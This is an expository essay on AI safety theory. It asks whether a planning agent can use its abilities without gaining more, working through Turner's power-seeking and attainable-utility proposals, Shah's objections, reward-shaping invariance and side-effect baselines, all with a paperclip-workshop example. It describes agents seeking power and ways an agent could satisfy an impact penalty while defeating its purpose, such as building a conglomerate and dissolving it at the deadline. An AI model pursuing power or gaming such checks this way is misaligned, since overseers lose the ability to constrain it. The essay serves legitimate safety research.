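# Using an ability versus gaining more of it: can the two be separated for planning agents?

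## Planning agents, value, and the proposal to forbid gains in ability

A planning agent is a system that chooses its actions by their expected consequences over time. Examples are a chess program that searches several moves ahead and, loosely, a person saving for a house. Such an agent both uses the abilities it has (exercise) and acquires more (expansion). A baker exercises an ability by baking with the oven in the shop and expands it by buying another oven.

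Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have wanted agents that use their abilities without expanding them. Such an agent, if given the task of making paperclips, would use what it already had and would not acquire factories, money or influence to make more. It is hard to tell which actions this restriction rules out, because an agent that plans will often acquire something today to use it tomorrow.

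### States, rewards and values

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act so as to collect reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the model that nearly everyone in this dispute uses.

At each time step, the world is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. The agent then receives a number, the reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a new state. This move may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

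Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors. Tools, stocks, money and even limbs are therefore features of the state. In this model, most of what people ordinarily call an agent's ability is part of its state, and gaining ability means getting to a better state.

The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, gamma, is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by gamma, the one after that by gamma squared, and so on. This keeps the total finite even if the agent runs forever. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − gamma), which is 10 when gamma is 0.9. A higher gamma makes the agent more far-sighted. When gamma is 0, the agent cares only about the next reward, and Sutton and Barto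 call such an agent myopic.

Two quantities follow. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the most discounted reward that any policy could be expected to collect from that state onward. The action value, Q*(s,a), is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. One equation connects them:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + gamma × (expected V* of the next state)

The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is the value of the state it leads to. V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions available in s. An agent that knows V* can therefore act optimally by looking only one step ahead, since V* already accounts for everything that could come later.

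Sutton and Barto illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can keep searching and risk running flat, in which case it must be rescued and receives a reward of −3. It can also wait for someone to bring it a can, or recharge, which collects no cans. Recharging can still be the best action, because all of its value comes from the second term of the equation. Few people would call this power-seeking, but recharging does leave the robot better able to collect cans.

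That way of talking has a formal counterpart in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which treats V* for a reward function R as capturing the agent's ability to achieve the goal that R describes. V* is also commonly called attainable utility in this literature.

### Why anyone wanted a line

Some things are useful for almost any goal. Staying switched on and having money, for example, help an agent whether it is making paperclips or curing diseases. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this observation into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share many intermediate ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the intermediate goals usually proposed, including survival, resources, information, better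 reasoning, and keeping one's final goals from being altered. He suggests that most of them, perhaps all, are forms of power or contribute to it.

Tarsney describes a situation by the range of results an agent could bring about from it, where a result is a set of odds over final outcomes. He then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. If one situation offers every result that another does, and more, this agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the wider range extends past the narrower one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some small risk to get there. But most real choices make some results available and rule out others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle every such case without knowledge of what the agent wants. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some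 truth but may be less useful for prediction than people have hoped, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Turner and colleagues prove a related result in the reinforcement-learning model. In environments with certain symmetries, which often arise where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The theorems apply to optimal policies, not to the imperfect ones that real training produces.

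The newest critique, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), disputes a different step in the argument. Thorstad accepts that power would help with a wide range of goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for disaster must show that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this. His objection is a good one against any claim that disaster is the default. It is weaker against the case for a safeguard, since a designer who is unsure what an agent cares about might want one anyway.

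Alex Turner, lead author on the power-seeking theorems, had such a safeguard in mind. Posting online as TurnTrout, he stated its premise as a conjecture in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020). He proposed that the best policy for an unaligned goal tends to cause a catastrophe because such a goal gives the agent an incentive to seek power. An unaligned goal is, roughly, one whose best pursuit is not what people want. A critic pointed out that an agent designing new viruses in a laboratory might accidentally let one escape and kill everyone without having sought any power. Turner accepted that other kinds of catastrophe can happen, but held that the incentive towards catastrophe usually comes from the agent's interest in becoming more able to achieve its own goal.

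If that is right, one remedy is the agent Turner proposed, which would "optimize the objective, without becoming more able to optimize the objective". It would receive its reward for the task minus a penalty that grew as its actions changed its power. Turner expected a paperclip agent of this kind to make narrow improvements in the efficiency of production, rather than build lots of factories, copy itself or sit idle. But a more efficient process is, on its face, a gain in the ability to make clips. The penalty could presumably allow small gains and stop large ones, but then the proposal would only limit gains in ability, although its wording forbids them.

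The idea was appealing because designers would only have to watch the agent's own abilities, without writing down human values or tracing every physical effect of the agent's actions. Turner conceded that the same restraint would hold back an agent with good aims. He put the chance that the conjecture was true at 70 percent, and the chance that any simple formula would avert catastrophe at 25 percent. Critics soon replied that the proposal had no clear meaning for an agent that plans, and the equations Turner wrote to implement it had separate problems.

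Turner has since added a warning to these essays that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system it trains, because reward in training acts more like an adjustment to what the system learns than like a target. The warning matters for predictions about trained systems, but it doesn't affect the puzzle about exercise and expansion, which concerns agents that do plan towards R, however they came to do so.

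### A paperclip workshop

A small example makes the proposal easier to test. An agent runs a workshop with k machines, and each day it does one of these things:

- it makes clips, k of them, for a reward of k;
- it builds one more machine, and makes no clips that day;
- it waits, and nothing changes.

Machines never wear out, materials are free, and gamma is 0.9. The number of machines is the whole of the state.

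If an agent with k machines makes clips forever, it earns k a day, which is worth k/(1 − 0.9) = 10k in total. A workshop with one machine is therefore worth 10 on this plan. If the agent instead builds one machine today and makes clips from tomorrow, it earns nothing today, and the workshop will be worth 10(k + 1) tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 10(k + 1) = 9k + 9 today. Building is better when 9k + 9 is more than 10k, which is true when k is below 9. With eight machines, building gives 81 and making clips gives 80. With nine, both give 90, and with ten, building gives 99 and making clips gives 100. So building is better until k = 9, and V*(9) = 90.

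The smaller workshops follow by working backwards. Below nine machines the best action is to build, which pays nothing today, so each state is worth 0.9 times the state above it. That gives V*(8) = 0.9 × 90 = 81 and V*(7) = 72.9, and so on down to V*(2) = 0.9⁷ × 90 = 43.0 and V*(1) = 0.9⁸ × 90 = 38.7. The action values for several sizes of workshop are these:

| Machines | Q* of making | Q* of building | Q* of waiting | V* |
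|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| 2 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 38.7 | 43.0 |
| 8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

In the top row, for instance, making yields 1 today and leaves one machine, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 38.7, which is 35.9. Building yields 0 today and leaves two machines, so its value is 0.9 × 43.0, which is 38.7.

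Starting with one machine, the best plan is therefore to make no clips for eight days and then nine a day from then on. By the end of the ninth day, this agent has made nine clips, the same number as an agent that made one a day from the start, and after that it pulls ahead. The agent gets no reward for the machines themselves. It builds them because they let it make more clips later, and it values those later clips enough to wait for them. This is a small example of instrumental convergence.

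In the workshop, expansion is useful to the agent only while k is below gamma/(1 − gamma), so the agent eventually stops building. The limit is higher for a more patient agent. An agent with gamma at 0.99 would go on to 99 machines, while one with gamma at 0.5 would have no reason to build even one.

In a changed version of the example, the workshop has one machine and there is no way to build another. Steel is no longer at hand, so each clip takes two days, one to fetch a piece of steel and one to bend it. The agent can hold one piece at a time and keep it overnight, and it may still wait. Bending a clip earns 1, and fetching earns nothing.

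There are two states here, with steel and without. The best plan is to alternate, so

V*(without steel) = 0 + 0.9 × V*(with steel)

V*(with steel) = 1 + 0.9 × V*(without steel)

Putting the top equation into the bottom one gives V*(with steel) = 1 + 0.81 × V*(with steel), so V*(with steel) is 1/0.19, or 5.26. Without steel the workshop is worth 0.9 times that, or 4.74. Fetching steel raises the value from 4.74 to 5.26, and bending the clip lowers it back to 4.74.

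It is unclear which of these actions Turner's agent should avoid. Making clips with the machines on the floor looks like exercise, as does bending steel already in hand. Building a machine looks like expansion, and is close to what the proposal was meant to prevent. Fetching steel looks like an ordinary part of the job, and an agent that refused to do it would never make a clip. Yet a day spent fetching steel or building a machine produces no clips, and leaves the agent able to get more reward from then on than it could have expected that morning. Either fetching is a small expansion, or building is a slow way of making clips, or something else distinguishes the two actions.

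## The objection that the two differ only in immediate reward

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking theorems, made an argument that puts fetching steel and building a machine in the same category. In comments on Turner's essays, he wrote that optimizing for some quantity X means acting over a period of time in whatever way raises X the most. An agent becomes more able to optimize for X when it does something now that lets its later actions raise X further than they otherwise could. A planning agent does this constantly as part of optimizing, and the only other actions are those that pay off immediately. An agent told to optimize without becoming more able would therefore have to be greedy, always taking the largest immediate reward, and Shah thought such an agent would be useless. He made the same argument in algebra against the penalty Turner had proposed.

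Shah thought a plan that simply kept an agent's power low would probably work. But he couldn't make sense of telling an agent to optimize a reward without becoming more able to optimize that same reward.

An earlier commenter had raised a related doubt, asking whether an agent that can become more able to maximize its reward already has that ability. In the workshop, an agent with one machine has a V* of 38.7, far above the 10 it would get by making one clip a day, because V* already counts the eight machines it will build. On this version of the objection, the agent gains nothing new by building them. Shah's version allows that the agent gains something, but holds that such gains are part of what planning is. Turner replied to the commenter that being able to get a return of 10 from one's current position is very different from having taken over the planet and being fairly sure of getting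 100.

### The factory manager

Turner answered Shah with a story about a factory. Its owner tells Shah, the manager, to make a lot of paperclips this month, and adds that he will fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah could obey without being greedy. He could foresee problems and prevent them, as long as capacity stayed where it started. Turner thought this a natural idea, whatever the faults of particular formulas for it, and he asked Shah to compare three plans:

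- make ten clips a day;
- make ten clips a day, but also take over the planet and control a conglomerate that could turn out millions a day and never does;
- take over the planet and make millions of clips a day.

An agent that makes ten clips a day collects the same reward whether or not it owns an idle conglomerate, but its V*, the most it could collect, is much higher if it does. So an agent can be more able without being more productive, which gives "more able" a meaning of its own. But no agent planning well towards R would take over the planet's factories and leave them idle. A planner chooses between making ten clips a day and making millions, and if it chooses millions, it both gains the ability and uses it.

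Shah replied that the order made sense to him only because Turner had named the forbidden things, and because he already had some grasp of capacity and machine upgrades. Even then, he was unsure how far the order went. He asked whether he could repair broken machines, buy a new factory, or force the workers to stay longer. He also asked about using propaganda so effective that other people gave him their paperclips, and about switching to a different source of steel that reduced the defect rate. Finally, he asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer.

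Some of these cases are borderline, but that doesn't show that the distinction is empty. Accountants have workable rules for several of them, because they have to decide whether a bill was for upkeep or improvement. The rest are harder because they raise output in different ways. Longer hours get more clips out of the same machines, and propaganda gets clips without producing any. Better steel yields more good clips without adding machines, and is the kind of narrow efficiency gain that Turner had expected his paperclip agent to make. A ban worded in terms of machines would allow all of these, while a ban on anything that raises later output would stop them all and repairs as well.

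The cancer question is harder still, because most of the work of finding a cure is learning things that make a cure easier to find. Researchers are hardly ever just running the equipment they have. Turner called these good questions but still felt the idea had some merit. He said he would either write about it more fully or, after thinking it over, explain why he agreed with Shah.

### The argument and the two terms

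As a set of premises, Shah's argument runs like this:

1. To optimize for X is to choose actions over a period of time so that X goes as high as possible.
2. To become more able to optimize for X is to act now so that later actions can raise X more than they otherwise would have.
3. A planner chooses an action for the reward it brings at once, for what it makes possible later, or for both.
4. Choosing an action for what it makes possible later is a case of becoming more able.
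5. So a planner that may not become more able can choose actions only for the reward they bring at once.

The premise about how planners choose is just the equation for Q*, whose two terms split the workshop figures as follows.

| Situation | Action | Immediate reward | Later value | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Make clips | 1 | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| One machine | Build | 0 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
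| One machine | Wait | 0 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| No steel | Fetch | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| No steel | Wait | 0 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Steel in hand | Bend | 1 | 4.26 | 5.26 |
| Steel in hand | Wait | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

In the workshop with machines, the split sorts making clips and building as most people would, but it groups fetching steel with building. Making clips beats waiting only in immediate reward, while building and fetching steel beat waiting only in later value. An agent that ignored later value would be useless in the way Shah had in mind, because it would assign 0 to both fetching and waiting and have no reason to fetch steel.

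The objection's weak premise is that every choice made for later value is a gain in ability. Suppose the workshop has one machine, no way to build another, and a belt that is about to snap. The agent can replace the belt today, or it can make one last clip and lose the machine for good. The clip is worth 1. Replacing the belt is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, all of it later value, but it only preserves the one working machine the agent already had, so the agent gains no ability.

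Whether the repair counts as becoming more able depends on the comparison. Shah's definition compares the agent with how it would otherwise have been. Without the new belt it would have had no machine, so the repair is a gain. Turner's factory owner compares the factory with how it stood at the start of the month and finds no gain. On the owner's reading, Shah's conclusion doesn't follow, because a lot of planning, most of it upkeep, isn't greedy and adds no capacity. But this answer depends on a measure of capacity that doesn't come from Q*, here a count of machines. It also depends on comparing the factory month by month. An owner who compared the stockroom each evening with how it was that morning would find more steel whenever someone had fetched some.

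### The length of a step

The split between immediate reward and later value depends on how long a step is. If two days in the steel workshop count as one step, the agent decides at the start of each step whether to spend the next two days producing a clip. The reward arrives on the second day, so at the start it is worth 0.9, and the discount factor for a two-day step is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of the workshop is 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74, as before. But the agent now starts and ends every step without steel, and V* is 4.74 both times, so the gain in ability disappears even though the agent does exactly what it did before.

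Shorter steps have the opposite effect. If a step lasts a minute, then walking to the bench, switching on the machine and loading the wire bring no immediate reward, and the agent does them only because they lead to the minute when a clip drops out. Nearly everything people would call making clips then counts as preparation.

For a stretch of n steps the general equation is

V*(s) = the largest expected value of (R₀ + gamma × R₁ + … + gammaⁿ⁻¹ × Rₙ₋₁ + gammaⁿ × V*(state after n steps))

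where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards received along the way. If the whole stretch counts as a single step, everything before the last term is immediate reward. For the workshop that starts with one machine, a one-day step gives 0 now and 38.7 later. A ten-day step gives 7.4 and 31.4, and a fifty-day step gives 38.3 and 0.5. The plan is the same in every case, and so is the total (give or take rounding).

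Whether an agent counts as greedy also depends on the length of the time step. An agent might care only about how many clips it makes in the next thirty days, with no discounting within that period. If it makes one clip a day, it ends up with 30. If it builds machines for fourteen days and then runs fifteen of them for the other sixteen, it ends up with 240. If the time step is a month, this agent is fully greedy because it values only the current step's reward, yet it spends nearly half its time on expansion.

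One difference between the two workshops remains when the steps are longer. Once a step covers a full round of work, fetching steel no longer shows up, because the steel has gone into the clip. Building still shows up after a ten-day or fifty-day step, because there are nine machines where there was one, and V* has risen from 38.7 to 90. This seems a better basis for the distinction than immediate reward, but it depends on how long things last. If machines fell apart within a month and the agent kept rebuilding them, monthly steps would hide the building too. The equation doesn't determine the length of a step, so somebody has to choose it, as the factory owner did in choosing a month.

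### Rewriting the reward

The split also depends on how the designer writes the reward, and a theorem about reward shaping applies here. Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may take a very long time to reach it by chance, so designers also reward progress along the way. These extra rewards can have unintended effects. In lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a 1998 case in which two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

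Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Phi(s), called its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s', add this to its reward:

gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s)

The agent gains reward for moving to a state with higher potential and loses reward for moving to one with lower potential. Within limits, the optimal policies stay the same whatever potentials the designer chooses.

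The proof subtracts Phi(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*(s,a), then adds and subtracts gamma × Phi(s') inside the expectation on the right. This gives the same kind of equation for the new reward, with Q*(s,a) − Phi(s) in place of Q*(s,a). Every action available in s loses the same amount of value, Phi(s), so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that the same shift holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

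*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains this another way, by adding up the discounted extra rewards along a whole run. The potentials in the middle cancel, leaving minus the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change, plus a discounted potential at the far end, which shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Single steps can still carry large extra rewards. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), individual steps in a loop may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping, so the claim sometimes made that going round a loop earns no shaping reward is too strong.

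Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, this kind of addition and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to keep every best policy best.

In the workshop, let the potential be Phi = 10k, where k is again the number of machines. This is what k machines are worth if the agent makes clips with them forever. It has no upper limit, but the agent can add only one machine a day while the discount takes off a tenth a day, so the end term still shrinks to nothing. The new rewards are:

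- for making clips, k + 0.9 × 10k − 10k = 0;
- for building, 0 + 0.9 × 10(k + 1) − 10k = 9 − k;
- for waiting, 0 + 0.9 × 10k − 10k = −k.

The agent now gets nothing for making clips and gets paid on the spot for building machines, as long as it has fewer than nine. With one machine, the figures compare like this:

| Action | Original reward now | Original later value | New reward now | New later value |
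|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make clips | 1 | 34.9 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Build | 0 | 38.7 | 8 | 20.7 |
| Wait | 0 | 34.9 | −1 | 25.9 |

Each new pair of figures adds up to 10 less than the old pair, so the agent still builds. But building now counts as using an ability, not gaining more of it. Before, the agent gave up a day's clips for the sake of later reward, whereas now building earns a reward of 8 today and reduces later reward, just as bending a piece of steel does. The new V* falls from 28.7 with one machine to 0 with nine, so by the new reward the agent becomes less able with every machine it adds.

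Making clips still earns k more immediate reward than waiting, because both leave the agent with the same machines and so the same potential. A different potential removes this difference too. Suppose the state also records yesterday's output, and the customer pays for each clip a day late, with interest, at 1/0.9 = 1.11 per clip. This is also a shaping reward, with potential −(yesterday's output)/0.9. Today's reward now depends only on what the agent did yesterday, so no action changes the immediate reward. A greedy agent therefore has no reason to choose one action over another, while a planner behaves as it did before.

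At the other extreme, Klassen points out that a designer could use V* itself as the potential, which makes every state's remaining value zero. When the agent has one machine, building another then gives a reward of 0, making clips gives −2.9 and waiting gives −3.9. An agent that considered only the next reward would build all eight machines.

### What the theorem rules out

A test based only on what an agent does in each state cannot sort its actions by whether it does them for immediate reward. The agent rewarded for clips and the agent rewarded for machines do the same thing in every state, so the test has to classify building the same way for both, even though their rewards call for opposite classifications. Watching the agent's mistakes doesn't help much either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the same shift to "soft" action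 values, which researchers use to model agents that favour better actions without always taking the best. Those agents also behave the same under both rewards.

This counts against Turner, Shah, and anyone else who hopes to find the line between exercise and expansion inside the agent's planning. Shah's argument treated immediate reward as the only real difference between the two, but a designer can freely shift that difference without changing anything the agent does. So immediate reward can hardly be what people mean when they tell someone to run a factory without changing its capacity.

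The theorem does not rule out two ways to distinguish using an ability from gaining more of it. One relies on facts about the world. Both agents in the example go from one machine to nine, so a rule about machines treats them the same, whichever reward they have. The factory owner gave this kind of rule, and it still has to handle Shah's list of hard cases. The other way treats one reward as the true one. A designer may say that the goal is to make clips, that machines matter only as a means to that goal, and that a reward for building machines misdescribes the job even if it produces the same behaviour.

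That second answer is reasonable, but it requires knowing more than the reward the agent receives. Designers often add shaping to rewards on purpose. In one task from Klassen's slides, an agent collects numbered flags in order on its way to a goal, and the shaping potential rises with each flag. Picking up a flag, previously a means of finishing, now earns immediate reward. Only someone who knew what the designer wanted could tell that collecting flags wasn't an end in itself.

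### Instrumental and terminal actions

Researchers on side effects needed a similar distinction for another purpose. They penalize an agent by comparing the world with an inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so people would want it to close the door. But if the baseline is reset at every step, then once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, and the agent has no incentive to prevent the damage.

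Comparing with inaction from the very beginning solves this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the agent may take it off, collect the reward, and put it back to bring the world closer to that baseline. Daniel Filan, who interviewed both Krakovna and Turner for the podcast AXRP (2021), gave Turner a grimmer example, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

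Filan suggested separating instrumental actions from terminal ones, an idea he said had come up in conversation with Krakovna. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which was only a way of getting to the store, but keep the effects of curing cancer, which was its goal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, had already distinguished states that are instrumental to a task from states that are consequences of it. For tasks with a definite goal, they proposed making the distinction precise by drawing a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings and finding the goal in it. Whatever the goal directly causes is protected, and the agent may undo the other effects.

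In the workshop, the labels alone add nothing new. Fetching steel and building a machine are both instrumental, so the line falls where Shah's did. The instruction to undo instrumental effects separates the two cases, as longer steps did. Once the agent has bent the clip, there is no steel left to put back, but the eight extra machines are still on the floor and the agent would have to take them apart. However, an agent could satisfy this rule by running a planet-wide conglomerate for years and dissolving it on the last day. The workshop also has no last day, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how their method would apply to tasks like this one, which give reward along the way and never reach a goal.

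A distinction based on immediate reward also has the problems of specifying rewards. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to show which effects belong to the task, for example by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it pursue those states and ignore any harm that results. Some tasks have no final state to reward. Finally, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

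In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), offered the fallback of restarting the comparison with inaction whenever the agent receives a task reward, provided that rewards are rare and include no shaping terms. The door example shows why this condition matters. Suppose a designer gives the agent a small reward for opening the door, to help it learn faster. The best way to the store doesn't change, but the comparison now restarts with the door open, so the broken vase becomes the default again and the agent loses its reason to close the door.

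Krakovna told Filan that her ideas for handling the desired effects of a finished task felt "a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer. Turner could imagine the instrumental–terminal distinction working for practical purposes, but he told AXRP that he expected it to get messy as a general solution and to be exploitable in edge cases. He had also grown more doubtful about his own proposal and was leaning toward thinking there is no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power while it maximizes a utility function. He still thought it might make sense to measure an agent's ability to pursue its main goal and penalize enormous increases, while leaving the agent free to make its widgets.

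## Why a perfect planner never gains ability by its own lights

Shah's first argument implies that a planner gains ability all the time. A second argument, from an exchange between Shah and Turner, implies that an agent that plans perfectly and predicts its world correctly never gains any. The early commenter came close to this second argument by asking whether an agent that can become more able already has that ability. Both arguments can be right because they compare the agent with different things.

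The second one starts from Turner's account of impact. In his essays, an event has an impact on someone when it changes their beliefs about how well they can get what they want, so becoming more able means those beliefs change for the better. Shah pointed out that in a deterministic world, meaning one without chance, an optimal agent carrying out its best plan never has to change these beliefs, because it knew from the start what it would collect. By this definition, even building a factory has no impact on the agent that builds it.

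### A total that stays constant

When the agent takes the best action, V* is the reward for that action plus gamma times the expected V* of the next state, which splits up in the same way. In a world without chance, the following total is therefore the same after any number of steps t:

R₀ + gamma × R₁ + … + gammaᵗ⁻¹ × Rₜ₋₁ + gammaᵗ × V*(state after t steps)

The terms before the last one are the reward the agent has already collected, and the last term is the reward it can still get. Valued as of the first day, they always add up to V* of the starting state.

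In the workshop that starts with one machine, the figures run like this:

| Days passed | Machines | V* that morning | V* discounted to day one | Clips so far, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 0 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 59.0 | 38.7 | 0 | 38.7 |
| 8 | 9 | 90.0 | 38.7 | 0 | 38.7 |
| 18 | 9 | 90.0 | 13.5 | 25.2 | 38.7 |
| 28 | 9 | 90.0 | 4.7 | 34.0 | 38.7 |

V* climbs from 38.7 to 90 over the eight days of building only because the same future clips get closer. A bond's price rises for the same reason. If money a year from now is worth a tenth less than money today, a bond that pays 90 in eight years is worth 38.7 now. Its price goes up every year, but when it pays out, the owner is no better off than she expected when she bought it.

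If the agent makes a clip on the first morning when it should have built a machine, the total drops from 38.7 to 35.9. But no action can raise the total, since V* already assumes the best action at every step. Similarly, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play by both sides, and a move can preserve or worsen that result for the player who makes it, but can't improve it.

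Without discounting, even the climb in V* disappears. On the first morning, the agent from the previous section that cares only about the next thirty days can make at most 240 clips. After fourteen days of building, the figure is still 240, and it then falls by 15 a day until it reaches zero. The agent goes from one machine to fifteen without its remaining value ever rising, so an agent told not to let that value rise from one morning to the next could still build all the new machines.

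(This depends on rewards never being negative. If each machine cost the agent a reward of −5, its remaining value would go up by 5 each time it paid.)

### What chance changes

Turner agreed with Shah and added that an optimal agent gains nothing on average even when chance is involved. Luck can push its total up or down, but its expected total tomorrow always equals its total today. Turner called this conservation of expected attainable utility. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. Beliefs follow a similar rule, since someone who expects to be more confident of a claim tomorrow should already be more confident of it today.

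Suppose that each attempt to build a machine fails half the time and wastes the day. This makes building less attractive, and the best plan is now to keep trying until there are five machines and then make clips. V* is 22.4 with one machine and 27.4 with two. After the first attempt, the agent's workshop is worth either 27.4 or 22.4, which becomes 24.6 or 20.2 when discounted by a day. These average 22.4, the value the agent started with. A success puts the agent 2.2 ahead of what it expected, and a failure 2.2 behind.

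This agent is almost certain to end up with five machines. But the only gains it notices come from lucky days, and it expects the losses on unlucky days to cancel them out.

Shah thought that penalties based on other goals avoided some of this difficulty. An agent that makes clips isn't doing its best for some unrelated reward, so its estimate of how much of that reward it could get will change as it works. The estimate does change, but the same total, worked out for the unrelated reward, can only be expected to hold steady or fall, whatever the agent does. To produce a gain, a penalty that measures other goals also has to compare the agent with something other than its own forecast.

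### The value of the present position

Conservation made Turner more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power". If someone thinks an agent is gaining power, he asked, "gaining power compared to what?" In a sense, he wrote, the agent "always had" that power, and "the only thing that happens is that we realize it". He still thought his formal measure of power was correct, but he suspected that people use a possibly clumsy rule of thumb when they judge that someone else is gaining power.

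His reply to the early commenter, which contrasted a return of 10 with the 100 open to an agent that has taken over the planet, points to what the argument leaves out, which is the effect on everyone else. Suppose that the 10 comes entirely from a one-in-ten chance of taking over the planet, with nothing if the attempt fails and no discounting. Success leaves the agent 90 better off than it expected and failure leaves it 10 worse off, so on average it gains nothing, as conservation requires. But if the attempt succeeds, everyone else has to live with an agent that controls the planet, when before it was only one that might try to.

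In ordinary speech, ability mostly means what someone can do from their present position, and that position changes even for an agent that was certain of success. A medical student may be sure to qualify as a surgeon, but nobody would say she can operate today. Likewise, the workshop can make one clip a day on the first morning and nine a day on the ninth, however well the agent foresaw the increase.

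Turner later explained his intention with a picture like this. A walker stands on land 1,050 feet above sea level and may explore anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. His elevation depends on where he is standing, so knowing the way to a summit doesn't raise it.

V* can also measure a position, if we don't discount it back to the first day. By that measure the workshop gains 51.3. The thirty-day version needs an extra step, because V* there also shrinks as the deadline approaches. To compare the two workshops fairly, we have to give each a fresh thirty days. One machine could then produce 240 clips and fifteen machines could produce 506, so the position has improved a great deal. But this comparison depends on someone choosing to reset the deadline.

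### Whose idea of power

Shah and Turner argued about how much this damaged Turner's proposal. Shah concluded that the proposal couldn't restrain a perfectly optimal agent if "more able" meant what it did in Turner's essays. He didn't think this was a disaster, because nobody is going to build one. That is fair, and real planners do surprise themselves, but the property is still awkward in a safeguard. The better an agent predicts the results of its plans, the less its own estimates will change when it carries them out, so a penalty on those changes would be weakest for the agents that people worry about most.

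Turner replied that he wanted to penalize gains in power as people intuitively see them, whatever his formal definition implied. Shah answered that even intuitively he wouldn't say that a perfect agent's power changes, and he asked for an example. Turner suggested that people intuitively think of power in terms of easily exploited opportunities, which an agent of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, getting a lot of money is a gain in power even for an agent that expected to get it.

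Shah objected that if the test is what people would perceive, the proposal is no different in kind from "be nice" or "follow norms", which would also work if anyone could specify them. Power was appealing because it might be defined without mentioning people, but he thought his original point would apply to any such definition. Turner still thought it was worth asking whether penalizing gains in power, in the intuitive sense, would solve the problem, even if every formal version was imperfect. They continued the discussion in private.

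Shah's dilemma rules out slightly too much. A count of machines and V* as a measure of position both go up when a perfect planner builds machines, and neither is defined in terms of people. His argument works against definitions that depend on a change in the agent's own beliefs. It doesn't rule out other definitions, though each of these needs something to compare the agent with.

### Four things to compare with

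Take a second workshop, where the agent can't build machines but a supplier will deliver eight of them on the ninth morning whatever the agent does. In the meantime it makes one clip a day. Its V* starts at 44.4, and on the ninth morning it is 90, the same as in the workshop where the agent built the machines itself. The gain in each workshop by that morning depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Agent builds eight machines | Supplier delivers eight machines |
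|---|---|---|
| What the agent itself had predicted | 0 | 0 |
| The workshop as it stood at the start | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| The workshop if the agent had waited for eight days | 51.3 | 0 |
| The estimate of an outsider who expected one clip a day forever | 80 | 80 |

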